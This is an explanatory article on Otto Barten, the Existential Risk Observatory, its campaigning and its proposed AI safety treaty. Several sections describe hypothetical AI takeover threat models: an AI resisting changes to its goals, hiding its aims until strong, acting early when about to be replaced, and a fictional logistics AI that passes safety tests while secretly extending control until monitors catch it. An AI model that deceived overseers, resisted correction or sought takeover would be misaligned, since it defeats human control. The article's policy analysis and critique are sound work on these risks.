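# Otto Barten, the Existential Risk Observatory and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty

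## Otto Barten and the Existential Risk Observatory

Otto Barten is a Dutch engineer who founded and directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a small Amsterdam nonprofit that tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing the public debate. He proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which states would halt unsafe AI training once public institutes judge the risk unacceptable.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential risk*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, lists asteroids and supervolcanoes as natural examples, and AI that does not share human aims and accidents in synthetic biology as man-made ones. Barten worries most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, and about whatever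 comes after it. Alignment is the work of making an AI act as intended. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. An AI pause is a halt, by agreement or by law, to the training of more capable general AI. PauseAI, a campaign movement that has often worked with Barten, wants the halt to last until people know how to do such training "safely and democratically".

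### From electric cars to extinction risk

When the Existential Risk Observatory introduced itself in August 2021, it said Barten had trained as a physicist and sustainable energy engineer, worked as a consultant, and founded and sold a start-up in smart charging for electric vehicles. His earlier concern was climate, but he moved on when he concluded that existential risks mattered even more. Van Heezik (2023) reported in *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* ("Runaway superintelligence"), a critical article in the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*, that Barten had been influenced by lectures by Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Van Heezik also describes Barten as a student when he announced the organisation, which is hard to reconcile with his having already sold a company.

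Barten started out on LessWrong, a forum where people were debating AI risk long before ChatGPT. In December 2019 he posted there as otto.barten, asking for "non-AI people" to work on AGI risks. In October 2020 he asked for feedback on research proposals for an application to the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford. A month later he posted "Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?", which drew 36 comments. Two of his lasting ideas, that people outside the AI field should work on its risks and that AGI can be postponed, therefore predate the Observatory.

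According to London Futurists, a discussion group that later hosted Barten, the Observatory grew out of a group of Dutch researchers, entrepreneurs, engineers, activists and consultants who came together in early 2021. They set up the foundation in May of that year. Barten became president and ran it day to day. Joep Sauren, an entrepreneur, was treasurer, and Marko van der Wal, who worked at a publishing house, was secretary. The team also included a conference organiser, a marketer and two researchers. Nobody on the board came from AI research, though publishing experience was arguably more useful for the Observatory's plan to place articles in newspapers.

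### The chain from awareness to regulation

Barten's current strategy is to raise awareness of the risk through media work and events, making it politically possible to lower the risk through regulation.

In 2021, the Observatory expected awareness to bring the field more talent, money and institutes, higher priority and a greater diversity of people, but it did not list regulation. By April 2023, when it wrote up its first debate with members of parliament, it listed support for "risk-reducing regulation" first. In a fundraising appeal of November 2024, Barten named low public awareness as a major reason why such regulation fails: "Why solve a problem one does not see in the first place?" One of his examples was SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The example fits his argument awkwardly, because the state's legislators passed the bill and the governor vetoed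 it.

The shift changes what would count as success. A few hundred well-placed readers might be enough to bring new researchers and donors into a tiny field. Passing a law requires the support of either a good part of the electorate or the right politicians, and the Observatory has tried to reach both. Its op-eds are for general readers, and its debates are for the journalists, scientists, officials and MPs it calls "leaders of the societal debate". In a 2022 update, the Observatory leaned towards reaching these leaders. It had found that people are mostly informed in person, and that the leaders then inform everyone else.

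In its founding post, the Observatory gave two reasons for choosing newspapers and magazines over social media. An op-ed leaves room for careful wording, whereas a social media post may need to be more sensational than its author would like, and a well-known publication lends credibility to the message. The Observatory also ran paid social media campaigns, which reached about 300,000 people in 2021, partly to find out whether AI, climate, pandemics or personal impact worked best to introduce the subject. Barten, its founder, has since recommended in an EA Forum comment that funders support the best social media work, the best traditional media work and some direct lobbying, so as not to rely on a single method.

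Many people who worked on existential risk distrusted publicity in those years. They feared that it would cause panic or fatalism, split opinion along party lines, or spread information hazards (true information that helps someone do harm). The Observatory promised to leave out technical detail about how a catastrophe might happen. It had also read the social media responses to earlier articles in outlets such as *The Guardian* and *The Economist* and had seen little panic. This is weak evidence, since people who despair quietly do not post replies, but most critics of publicity had checked less.

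### Op-eds

The Observatory's first target was to raise the number of articles on existential risk in major Dutch outlets by 25% by the end of March 2022. It counted seven articles in the national print press in 2021 that it had nothing to do with, and added two of its own, in *De Telegraaf* and *Het Parool*, an increase of 29%. That percentage reflects how little had been published on the subject as much as the Observatory's reach, although the two papers claimed about 1.2 million readers combined. The method, which was simple enough to copy, was to find an academic ally, hire a freelance press officer with a background in journalism, write the piece together, send it to journalists who already cared about the subject, and try again after a rejection.

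To choose where to work in 2022, the Observatory compared six countries by how much each needed more awareness of existential risk and how well a small Dutch team could work there. It chose the Netherlands and the United States. Its American work succeeded through op-eds in TIME, whose *Otto Barten* page lists four.

| Date | Outlet | Piece | Co-author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *De Telegraaf*, *Het Parool* | Two op-eds on existential risk, in Dutch | An academic, on one |
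| 2022 | A large Dutch newspaper | Two op-eds on AGI and what the Dutch government could do | A Future of Life Institute employee, on one |
| 27 February 2023 | TIME | "Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever" | Roman Yampolskiy |
| 20 July 2023 | TIME | "An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction" | Joep Meindertsma |
| 16 May 2024 | TIME | "How to Hit Pause on AI" | |
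| 15 November 2024 | TIME | "There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem" | |
| May 2025 | *South China Morning Post* | "US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty" | |

Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Meindertsma founded PauseAI, and the piece he wrote with Barten has the word "pause" in its headline. Salon's page *Otto Barten* also lists him as a writer. By November 2024, Barten counted the four TIME pieces and around 20 other media items over two years. The titles move from warning about the risk to proposing what to do about it, ending with the treaty.

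### Debates in Amsterdam, London, Bletchley and Paris

The Observatory held its first event, an online conference, in October 2021. In late March or April 2023, it held *Existential risks of artificial intelligence* at Pakhuis de Zwijger, a debate centre in Amsterdam, an event it later offered to others as a blueprint. The main speaker was Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, who appeared by video link. Two members of parliament joined the panel: Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD, then the largest governing party, and Lammert van Raan of the Party for the Animals. The panel also included an official from the interior ministry, a doctoral student in AI, and Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. All 320 free tickets were claimed. The event cost under €2,000 and took about four weeks of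 full-time work for two senior team members.

The Observatory invited no sceptic. Several people in the audience said they would have liked more debate, since most of the panel agreed. The organisers replied that a sceptic might have made it harder to win over the politicians, and that the opposing view is often heard elsewhere. That is a defensible choice for a single evening with two busy MPs, but it meant that neither MP saw the case tested against an informed opponent, which is what they would face in a committee room.

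Connor Leahy spoke remotely at a second Amsterdam evening, Pakhuis de Zwijger's *AI existential risk and what to do about it*. He ran Conjecture, a London company that researches AI safety. The panel included another MP, Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of the liberal party D66, as well as Meindertsma and Brakel. Pakhuis de Zwijger also devoted an evening to Meindertsma, *PauseAI's Joep Meindertsma*.

From the autumn of 2023 the Observatory tied its events to the international AI summits. It held the first of its *AI Summit Talks* in London with Conjecture, with a livestream. Over 250 people attended, and the speakers included Yampolskiy and the Conservative MP Robert Buckland. Barten announced the next event, *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*, for the afternoon of 31 October 2023 at Wilton Hall, just outside Bletchley Park, where world leaders met the next day for the first AI Safety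 Summit. The later line-up added the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, and Ron Roozendaal, a senior digital affairs official from the Dutch interior ministry.

The event for the Seoul summit, on 21 May 2024, was entirely online. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner, gave the keynote, and Otto Barten had announced an opening by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. Three of the six panellists were journalists, from TIME, *The Economist* and the Dutch daily *NRC*. David Wood, the chair of London Futurists, moderated but could not get through all the audience's questions. Wood (2024) published all 88 in *A potential goldmine of unanswered questions*. One that viewers had voted near the top was whether it matters more to inform the public or high-level decision makers, a question central to Barten's strategy.

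Bengio attended the Paris event in person. Barten hosted the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI Safety Debate with prof. Yoshua Bengio* at the Conservatoire National des Arts et Métiers, around the time of the AI Action Summit in February 2025. The panel again included journalists and a Dutch official, this time Emma Verhoeff of the foreign ministry's security policy department. The registration page lists 48 people as going, far fewer than in Amsterdam or London.

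Barten has said that these events helped to shift the summits' narratives towards concern for existential risk. That is hard to believe for Wilton Hall, at least, because van Heezik recounts that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had already quoted a public statement on extinction from AI in his speech of 26 October. By the Paris summit, attention was moving away from existential risk, and the Observatory complained in its own invitation that the summit left AI safety relatively unaddressed. The events did have the more modest but real achievement of getting journalists and officials into a room with Russell and Bengio.

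### What followed in Dutch politics

In its 2022 op-eds, the Observatory asked the Dutch government for small, cheap measures such as extra research on AI safety. On 28 March 2023, Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) made a similar request in *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz*, asking the government to look at how it could encourage new scientific work on AI safety, for instance through NWO, the national research funder. The motion passed unanimously, according to Pakhuis de Zwijger. However, she cited the speed of AI development and an earlier warning from the WRR, the government's scientific advisory council, that AI should fit society's norms and values, and mentioned neither extinction nor the Observatory. The vote also took place before the Amsterdam debate with Russell, so the debate cannot have caused it.

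After the Russell debate, both MPs on the panel initiated a follow-up meeting, and one proposed "what politics should do" as the topic. The Observatory wrote that AI risk was one of fifty issues for the MPs, and that they would probably do no more than meet more experts and use what they heard in parliamentary questions and motions.

Dutch members of parliament did submit motions and questions about AI. In October 2023, Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) cited the speed of AI in *Motie van de leden Rajkowski en Dekker-Abdulaziz* and asked the government to look into an advisory body, modelled on the Dutch Cyber Security Council, that could give quick advice before legislation was ready. The following April, Six Dijkstra (2024) came closer to the Observatory's subject in *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s*, which listed the risk that people lose their grip on advanced autonomous systems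 alongside cyber sabotage, mass surveillance and disinformation. That summer, in *Vragen van het lid Rajkowski (VVD)* (Rajkowski and Beljaarts, 2024), economics minister Beljaarts answered Rajkowski's questions about a letter in which employees called OpenAI reckless.

These events are consistent with the Observatory's forecast, but they would have been nearly as likely without the Observatory. ChatGPT had put AI on parliamentary agendas, and in March 2023 thousands of prominent people signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause. The only evidence linking the later motions to the Amsterdam evenings is the names of two MPs. Dutch parliamentary motions also do not bind the government.

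The press responded more visibly. In 2022, the Observatory reported that a leading columnist had written about AI and existential risk and that another journalist had proposed a public debate on it. After the Amsterdam evening, one journalist said the subject "is now suddenly a thing", and another interviewed Russell.

Van Heezik also quotes a critic, the TU Delft computer scientist Roel Dobbe, who thinks that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms and gives technology companies a convenient way to avoid regulation. Two Dutch digital rights organisations, Waag Futurelab and Bits of Freedom, refused to sign a June 2023 petition for political control of AI, although Meindertsma, one of its initiators, had already toned down the passages on existential risk to attract more signatures. Dobbe's point about avoiding regulation fits Barten poorly, since Barten asks for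 regulation that could stop the companies' most valuable work. The refusals are the bigger practical problem, because Barten's strategy needs broad public support and the groups most used to campaigning on technology would not sign.

### Money, staff and current projects

The founders paid for everything at first, and in January 2022 the Observatory called its dependence on their money and labour a key risk. Its first outside grant came later that year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund and the International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank, gave money later. Barten called all these amounts relatively modest. Van Heezik reported in 2023 that Barten worked at the Observatory full-time and that Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of Skype, sponsored it. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an early investor in the AI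 company Anthropic, and a regular on the Observatory's panels. Van Heezik suggests that public attention to safety could benefit an investor in a company that markets itself as the safe one. But a treaty that halts training would also restrict Anthropic, so Tallinn's financial interest is not clear-cut.

In November 2024 Barten had about five months of funding left. He estimated that an event would cost around $20,000, including travel, hotels and working hours. Those items explain most of the difference from the €2,000 evening in Amsterdam. A policy paper would cost about $18,000, and $35,000 would fund roughly two pieces in leading media and ten in smaller outlets. On budgets like these, one missed grant could have closed the organisation, but it survived, and in 2025 its LinkedIn page listed a staff of two to ten.

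That same year the Existential Risk Observatory urged funders there to "saturate the only benchmark that matters", by which it meant public awareness. On 22 January 2026 Barten, who signs himself Otto on the EA Forum, announced TakeOverBench.com, a website the Observatory made with PauseAI. It gathers AI models' scores on tests of dangerous capabilities to show how close a takeover might be. When a reader asked whether a score of 100% would mean a takeover, Barten said not really, because nobody knows at what level of capability one becomes possible.

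The Observatory's main research project of 2026, *Solving the Right Problem*, starts from that gap. The Observatory is working with the Future of Life Institute and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study threat models, the step-by-step accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. It has advertised an internship and asked other researchers to join. Barten wants to use each threat model to work out which capabilities are dangerous and where the red lines lie, and then check whether existing tests can detect them.

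## Why Barten puts regulation before alignment

Barten's argument for regulation starts from the claim that humans could permanently lose control of AI. He and Roman Yampolskiy presented it to a general audience in *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever*, an op-ed published in TIME on 27 February 2023. They argued that AI research is a cognitive task, so an AGI could do it, and each better AI could build a still better one, with no known theoretical limit. Nobody knows how to change the goal of an AI that is already improving itself. Such an AI would probably resist the attempt, because a new goal would interfere with its current one. It would probably also gather resources, because they help with almost any goal. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence.

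Yampolskiy is more pessimistic about alignment than most people who work on it. In a later article, *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, he and a co-author wrote that they believe the problem of controlling a self-improving AI has no solution. He told the writer of a Scientific American opinion piece that work on alignment might raise the chance of success from 1% to perhaps 2%.

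The TIME op-ed, which the Observatory later tested on readers, made milder requests. Barten and Yampolskiy wanted AI companies to add to the roughly 100 people then studying misalignment, and wanted experts to look into both safe design and international regulation. They did not ask for a pause. Their argument depends mostly on their premise about goals, which is also the hardest part to check. Companies routinely retrain their models, and the models do not stop them. Barten and Yampolskiy had in mind a much more capable AI that foresees the retraining and can prevent it, but they offered only an argument for this, not an experiment.

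### From postponing AGI to pausing it

In *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, posted on LessWrong in November 2020, Barten described two ways to bring the risk down to an acceptable level: solve alignment, or postpone AGI until someone has solved it, which might happen "anywhere between soon and never". He wanted to pursue both because nobody knew whether alignment would be solved in time. He argued that companies and academics had no incentive to wait, so states would have to enforce the delay. He also expected the threat of postponement to push companies to spend more on alignment.

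Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, had disagreed with him by telephone and online. Barten listed Kokotajlo's objections together with some he had met elsewhere, and answered them:

- *Calling for postponement would turn AI researchers against the people working on safety.* A separate group could do the calling, Barten replied.
- *Governments are hard to influence, and harder to influence well.* He agreed, but thought the possible gain justified trying.
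- *Computer hardware would keep improving while AGI research stood still, so the eventual jump could be faster and more dangerous.* He thought this needed more work.
- *An hour spent on safety research does more good.* Most people cannot do safety research, he answered, but many of them could argue for postponement.
- *A delay might hold back only the most careful developers.* His answer was a global treaty.

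Most of the people who replied thought the plan was unworkable. A commenter Barten called Adam saw no plausible way to enforce it. Another thought AI would be harder to restrict than biological weapons, because armies have never depended on germs and AI has many peaceful uses. A third wanted to win over AI researchers first and asked whether a law would still be necessary afterward. Barten had a better answer for those who doubted that politicians could judge the risk. He proposed a public body of experts with no ties to AI research, like the Dutch environmental planning agency, and said that in his experience engineers judge the risks of their own subject worse than outsiders do. The public institutes in his later treaty would have a similar job.

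By July 2023 the halt was his main demand. Barten and Meindertsma told TIME's readers that humanity had to choose between pausing at a safe level and risking its survival on the laboratories solving alignment. Under their plan, governments would ban the training of any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Regulators would estimate capability from the computation used in training and adjust the limit as algorithms became more efficient. The United States and Britain, home to the leading laboratories, could act at once, and other countries could join by treaty at that autumn's British summit. Later rules would prevent new consumer hardware from running large training jobs and require close monitoring of all hardware that could. Training could exceed the limit only after researchers had decisively solved alignment and someone had found a way to combine humanity's conflicting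 values.

They justified such strict conditions by arguing that people solve hard problems by trial and error, and that with a superintelligence there might be only one trial. Barten had made the same point in an earlier forum comment, drawing on his experience as an engineer.

Barten and Meindertsma were less careful in the op-ed about why humans would lose. They compared a conflict with a superintelligence to a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, who anyone can predict will win even though nobody can predict his moves. A commenter on the EA Forum replied that he could beat the best chess program if it started without its queen, and that Carlsen has a long record of winning, whereas there has never been a war between humans and AI. Another reader countered that AI would have the advantage in speed and knowledge. The criticism of the analogy is right, because humans start with control of the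 armies, the power stations and the off switches, and a chess comparison cannot show how much intelligence it would take to outweigh that advantage.

### The argument of August 2023

In July, solving alignment was still one of the conditions for going on. A month later, in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, Barten argued that even success would leave the danger in place. His reasoning runs as follows:

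1. One safe AI does not stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Barten calls this the evolutionary nature of the problem, since a single careless developer can undo the care of all the others.
2. Three things could protect humanity in the long run: a pivotal act, lasting regulation, or a world in which defensive AI reliably beats hostile AI.
3. The leading laboratories do not appear to plan a pivotal act. They and the governments talk about regulation that would keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands.
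4. The world would need that regulation even if one laboratory had aligned its AI, because other people could still run such an AI without safeguards, on purpose or by mistake.
5. Regulation that can exclude almost everyone can exclude the leading laboratories as well, which amounts to an AI pause.
6. If states can keep that up, they have removed the existential risk without anyone having solved alignment.

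A pivotal act is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a decisive action by the first aligned AI that stops anyone from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky is an American writer who helped to start the field of AI safety. His example is melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. Barten considers such an act illegal, even if a state carried it out, and notes that the AI might have to keep destroying new hardware forever. He also thinks it is unlikely to happen in time, because researchers would have to solve alignment before anyone built a superintelligence capable of a takeover, and the aligned AI would then have to carry out the act successfully. He thinks good enough regulation is more likely, especially if public awareness keeps growing, and bets that offense will beat defense. He gives no numbers for these judgments. He also allows that there may be more than three solutions and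 that they overlap, since a state might use aligned AI to enforce its rules.

The argument is a good objection to the idea that alignment is sufficient, but it gives weaker support to Barten's stronger claim that aligning an AGI "would not reduce existential risk". The regulation he describes as mainstream would shut out everyone except a few laboratories that regulators trust. An unaligned AI in one of those laboratories could still cause the catastrophe, so both alignment and regulation would be necessary. Alignment would be unnecessary only if the rules excluded the trusted laboratories too.

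Excluding those laboratories is also a different political task, even if the legal powers it needs are almost identical, as Barten says. A few companies with enormous data centres are easier to inspect than thousands of small developers, but they have the most money and the closest ties to government. They would support a rule that spares them, so a rule that excludes them would need a different coalition.

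Seth Herd starts from a similar premise in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* but reaches a different conclusion. Herd argues that if nobody performs a pivotal act, AGI will spread until someone attacks first, and that this is so obvious that the first group to control an AGI will probably attempt the act, even at some risk. If Herd is right, the laboratories' lack of an announced plan in 2023 is weak evidence of what they would do once they had an AGI.

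Barten kept to his position in his November 2024 TIME article, *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*. He added that alignment research had progressed much more slowly than AI itself and that nobody had settled which values to align a superintelligence to. By then, the regulation he had in mind was the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

### Objections from LessWrong and the EA Forum

On the EA Forum, a commenter named rileyharris suggested that one aligned AGI could make a difference by helping to detect and stop others. Barten answered that only a state could legally prevent people from building AI, so using an AGI this way would be a means of enforcing regulation. He thought this was realistic and even somewhat useful, but "pretty far-fetched" as a priority while the regulation did not exist.

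A LessWrong commenter made a more detailed version of the same objection in response to *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*. The commenter argued that an aligned AI that could do research and run industry could build an industrial base in space without violating any state's sovereignty. Any later AI would then have too few resources to compete, even if it caught up technologically. Wealth on that scale could also pay for physical protection against engineered diseases, secure software and missile defenses. On this view, a ban is still necessary after AGI only if alignment has failed.

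Barten replied that an aligned AI must follow human wishes, and that most humans would want to rein in its growing power. Persuading the public and its leaders to let the AI expand would take a long time, if it were possible at all. He also doubted that an AI strong enough to take over the world would necessarily be strong enough to industrialise space. The commenter answered that whoever had this kind of AI could soon disarm other nuclear powers, so governments would have to strike a deal with their rivals or expand fast. That makes slow democratic consent less likely than Barten assumed, but it helps his case because an agreement between states becomes more urgent.

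They also disagreed about how to win support for strict rules. The commenter thought research that demonstrated misalignment would help most. Barten had found in public debates that people readily believe AI might not share their aims, but have more trouble believing it could soon be powerful enough to take over.

Another commenter objected that an authority able to prevent unauthorised AI everywhere, permanently, would need surveillance powers and a stability that no state has ever had, and might lock in a despotic society. Barten answered that he did not want to ban AGI that companies could show to be safe, that the laboratories' own proposals required nearly the same enforcement, and that "we'll keep our democracies". The commenter then asked for an enforcement system that rulers could not turn against dissidents, and Barten did not provide one. His point about the laboratories' proposals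 shows that they face the same problem, but does not help solve it.

The argument over pivotal acts began when dr_s, a frequent commenter in the thread, called the idea "borderline insanity" because it would give an untested AI immense power and let it do whatever it judged best. A reader whom Barten called Oliver replied that this badly misunderstood the term, which Yudkowsky had introduced to make people state exactly what they would use an early AGI for, so that they would not have to trust its judgement. Another reader added that many supporters look for acts that need only a narrow AI, such as one that is superhuman in a single field of engineering, and that Barten's own post had also strayed from the term's usual meaning, though less than dr_s had.

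Barten estimated the chance that someone aligns a full superintelligence in time and that it then succeeds. A narrow system might be easier to make safe, so his estimate could be too low. The legal objection also applies to a narrow system, and dr_s put it more sharply than Barten had, calling a pivotal act a weapon that a minority uses to impose its will on everyone else. Barten replied that people who dismiss pivotal acts should offer an alternative, and that his was regulation.

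Several readers rejected the choice between regulation and alignment. One wrote that most people in AI governance expect regulation to buy time while better technology gradually strengthens both the rules and the defenses, provided that AI does not advance too suddenly. Barten had already allowed for such combinations. He admitted in the same thread that "at present we have no idea" which regulation would be sufficient. He also did not want to wait for a smaller disaster to prompt regulation, since there might not be one.

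### Whether defensive AI could protect people

Barten returned to the subject on 2 February 2024 with a LessWrong post titled "What Failure Looks Like is not an existential risk", adding in brackets that alignment would not solve the problem. The title is a reply to *What failure looks like*, an influential post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano describes a slow catastrophe, in which machine learning helps people pursue what they can measure at the expense of what they value, and a more sudden one, in which systems that seek influence come to dominate and then break down. Barten has not dismissed both scenarios, since in 2025 he and Samuel Martin cited the sudden one as an early account of an AI takeover.

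That citation comes from *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, which Barten and Martin published in July 2025. They asked whether intent-aligned AI, which does what its controllers want, could protect people from hostile takeover-level AI, which could seize power over humanity. In the first threat they considered, an AI might become deeply embedded in the economy and government, hide its aims and try to take over only once it was strong enough. In the second, a weaker AI might try early, because its developers were about to replace it or because it overrated its chances.

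The law is the most original part of their analysis. A defensive AI has owners whom a court can hold liable, so it has to stay within the law, while a hostile AI can steal, hack and deceive. Barten and Martin went through five legal forms that defensive AI could take:

| Form | What it could do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems | Has few powers outside them |
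| Police | Stop an AI that breaks the law | Must wait for a crime, and stay on its own territory |
| Army | Act against foreign systems | Must obey the law of war, cannot normally act against citizens, and could start a war |
| Security service | Act in secret, at home or abroad | Could cause escalation if another state found out |
| Sovereign | Perform the functions of a state or closely advise its leader | Might need a democratic mandate that voters would refuse |

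The owner of a hostile AI may also want it to take over, or may not believe that it could. Defenders would then have to act against the owner's wishes, and perhaps only the police could do so legally. Before a model first tries to pursue a goal in the world, governments with enough political support can already block it without using AI, and without that support a law-abiding defensive AI could not block it either. Barten and Martin therefore return to the need for public support for regulation, at least for this early stage.

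Barten and Martin may treat the law as more rigid than it is. States pass emergency powers quickly when they feel threatened. Barten and Martin acknowledge that looser rules for defensive AI are possible, though they expect such rules to be hard to pass and to carry their own dangers. A lawful defender also has advantages that a fugitive AI lacks, including public trust, money, staff and help from the authorities.

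Barten and Martin recommend a "Swiss cheese" defense with several imperfect layers, each of which catches some of what the others miss. One layer protects particular domains, such as computer networks and public health. Others test and monitor AI systems, or help officials make faster and better decisions. They illustrate this with a fictional logistics AI that passes its safety tests and secretly extends its control, until independent monitors notice and people shut it down. The story shows how the layers fit together, but it isn't evidence that real monitors would notice, because Barten and Martin chose the outcome.

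Barten and Martin counter the case for layered defense with what they call the single domain theorem, which says that if offense can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, offense defeats the entire defense. This is close to true by definition, so the argument depends on whether any single domain really is enough. If an attacker would have to get through several, the layers would work as intended. Barten and Martin concede that it is unclear how strong an AI would have to be in one domain. They rate biology as strongly favourable to the attacker at present and cyberspace as moderately so, and leave most other domains open or dependent on context. They call these ratings speculative.

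They conclude that the offense-defense balance remains uncertain, so humanity might face an existential threat even if alignment is technically solved. This is more cautious than Barten's 2023 bet, and it supports the weaker conclusion that nobody should rely on defensive AI alone.

In a later short draft, Barten applied the old argument about space to the defenders. If resources can bring a decisive advantage, he wrote, the defenders must control enough of them to beat anything an attacker could build from the rest. Companies, police forces and armies might never allow their AI to expand that far. A reader objected that large structures in space are fragile and easy to attack from Earth. Barten tended to agree, but thought an AI further away would raise the same problem.

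### How near and how likely

Barten's statements about how soon human-level AI might arrive have varied. In February 2023 he and Yampolskiy wrote that an ultraintelligent machine "may not be as far off as you think". That July, he and Meindertsma wrote that AI might already be getting close to human level. In November 2024 he noted that filling in the missing pieces of AGI could still take a long time, and that this was why many people found an immediate pause unpalatable. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, he wrote that it had disappointed many. In another post he called hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, one of the models' main limitations, and doubted that a simple fix proposed by OpenAI would be enough.

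Developments since 2023 have supported that year's warnings more than the hesitation that followed. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on LessWrong that month, djbinder found that 32 of the 100 open mathematical problems mentioned most often in papers had been solved within six months, a period when AI was producing many results. One reader who replied to Barten in August 2023 had expected flaws in reasoning to keep language models from becoming dangerous quickly. That expectation now looks much weaker.

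The feedback loop is harder to judge. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview published that November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. AI is contributing to AI research, but without the runaway acceleration the op-eds described. Barten and Meindertsma also wanted to stop at GPT-4, and developers have gone far past it without an AI takeover. A precautionary limit is supposed to leave a margin, but this one was so wide that a government adopting the limit would have given up years of useful products.

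Barten mostly relies on other people's figures for the probability of extinction. The February 2023 op-ed cites a survey in which nearly half of 731 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI. The July op-ed cites Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* and rates AI as more likely to cause extinction than climate change, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war combined. It also quotes Jaan Tallinn as saying he had met nobody in an AI laboratory who put the risk from training a next-generation model below 1%. Tallinn's fund had supported the Observatory the year before. Neither op-ed gives Barten's own estimate. In 2020 he had suggested that the exact number might not matter, since any extinction risk above roughly 1% would be too high.

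### Who would control an obedient AI

Barten also worries about AI that obeys its controllers. In a comment he wrote some time after November 2024, he considered an obedient AI capable of a takeover. If a technology executive controlled it, almost nobody else would have a say. Even without a coup, government control would leave everyone outside that country without one. He thought such control could be more intrusive than any today and might never end. He feared that the people left out would eventually not survive, citing how little sympathy rich countries show for people in starving or war-torn ones. He did not want an AI that acted on moral values instead of orders either, because he thought the choice of values would be irreversible and trusted nobody to make it.

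Barten wrote that the United Nations was the only body whose control he might accept, and he was surprised that every start-up was developing AGI while the UN was not. He did not explain how the UN would keep control of an AGI when five of its members can veto any decision of the Security Council. His fear is similar to that of the LessWrong commenter who expected a permanent ban to lead to despotism, but Barten fears the AI's owners, while the commenter fears the people enforcing the rules. As long as dangerous training requires large data centres, inspectors would need far less power than the owner of a takeover-level AI would have. If ordinary computers ever become sufficient for such training, inspectors would have to check homes and offices, and the commenter's objection would be much harder to answer.

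## Measuring public awareness and testing messages

Barten's strategy depends on voters and politicians taking the risk of extinction from AI seriously. Since December 2022, the Observatory has surveyed the public to find out how many people think of this risk. It has also shown several hundred people articles and videos about it and compared their answers before and after.

### The awareness question

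The survey asks people to list three events they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. Barten explains in the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that anyone who lists AI or something close to it counts as aware. "Robots" and "computers" qualify, but "technology" does not. The question doesn't mention AI, so it identifies people who connect AI with extinction without being prompted. The Observatory recruits about 300 participants per round through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and accepts only adults who live in the United States and speak fluent English.

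| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error (points) | Change since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 | |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3 | +5, probably more than chance |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 | +3, could be chance |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 | +9, probably more than chance |
| Summer 2026, by 19 August | 34% | ±5 | +10, probably more than chance |

The margins of error are the usual 95% ones, calculated as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) for a share p among n people. For 34% of 300 people, the margin is 5.4 points. A difference between two surveys has a larger margin than either survey alone. The rise from 24% to 34% is 10 points, give or take 7, and the rise from 12% to 15% is 3 points, give or take more than 5.

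Barten also wrote that awareness is growing faster. It rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by about 1.25 points a month after that. But the difference of 0.8 points a month has a margin of error of roughly 1.1, so the acceleration could be noise. Barten called this part "somewhat more speculative" and suspected that faster AI progress and a "rogue AI summer" with heavy media coverage had caused the latest rise.

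The first figure is for Americans only, although the experiment, which Barten summarised in *Paper Summary* (2023), covered both Americans and Dutch people. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, cite it as finding about 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands. The arithmetic also fits. Seven of the experiment's ten media items were in English, which at 50 people each makes 350 Americans, and 24 out of 350 is 6.9%, the more exact figure that the Existential Risk Observatory gave the following spring. The Observatory then described the rise from 6.9% to 12.3% as growth of 178%, but the correct figure is 78%.

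### What the percentage measures

Bias in the sample is a bigger problem than sampling error. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the research group Rethink Priorities, warned under Barten's summary that Prolific's members are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. He advised weighting the answers to match the population. When he repeated the warning under a later post and also asked about sample size, the Existential Risk Observatory replied that a small sample is enough to detect a large change, and that it would welcome bigger studies by others. This answers the question about size but not the concern about bias, because a larger sample can be just as biased.

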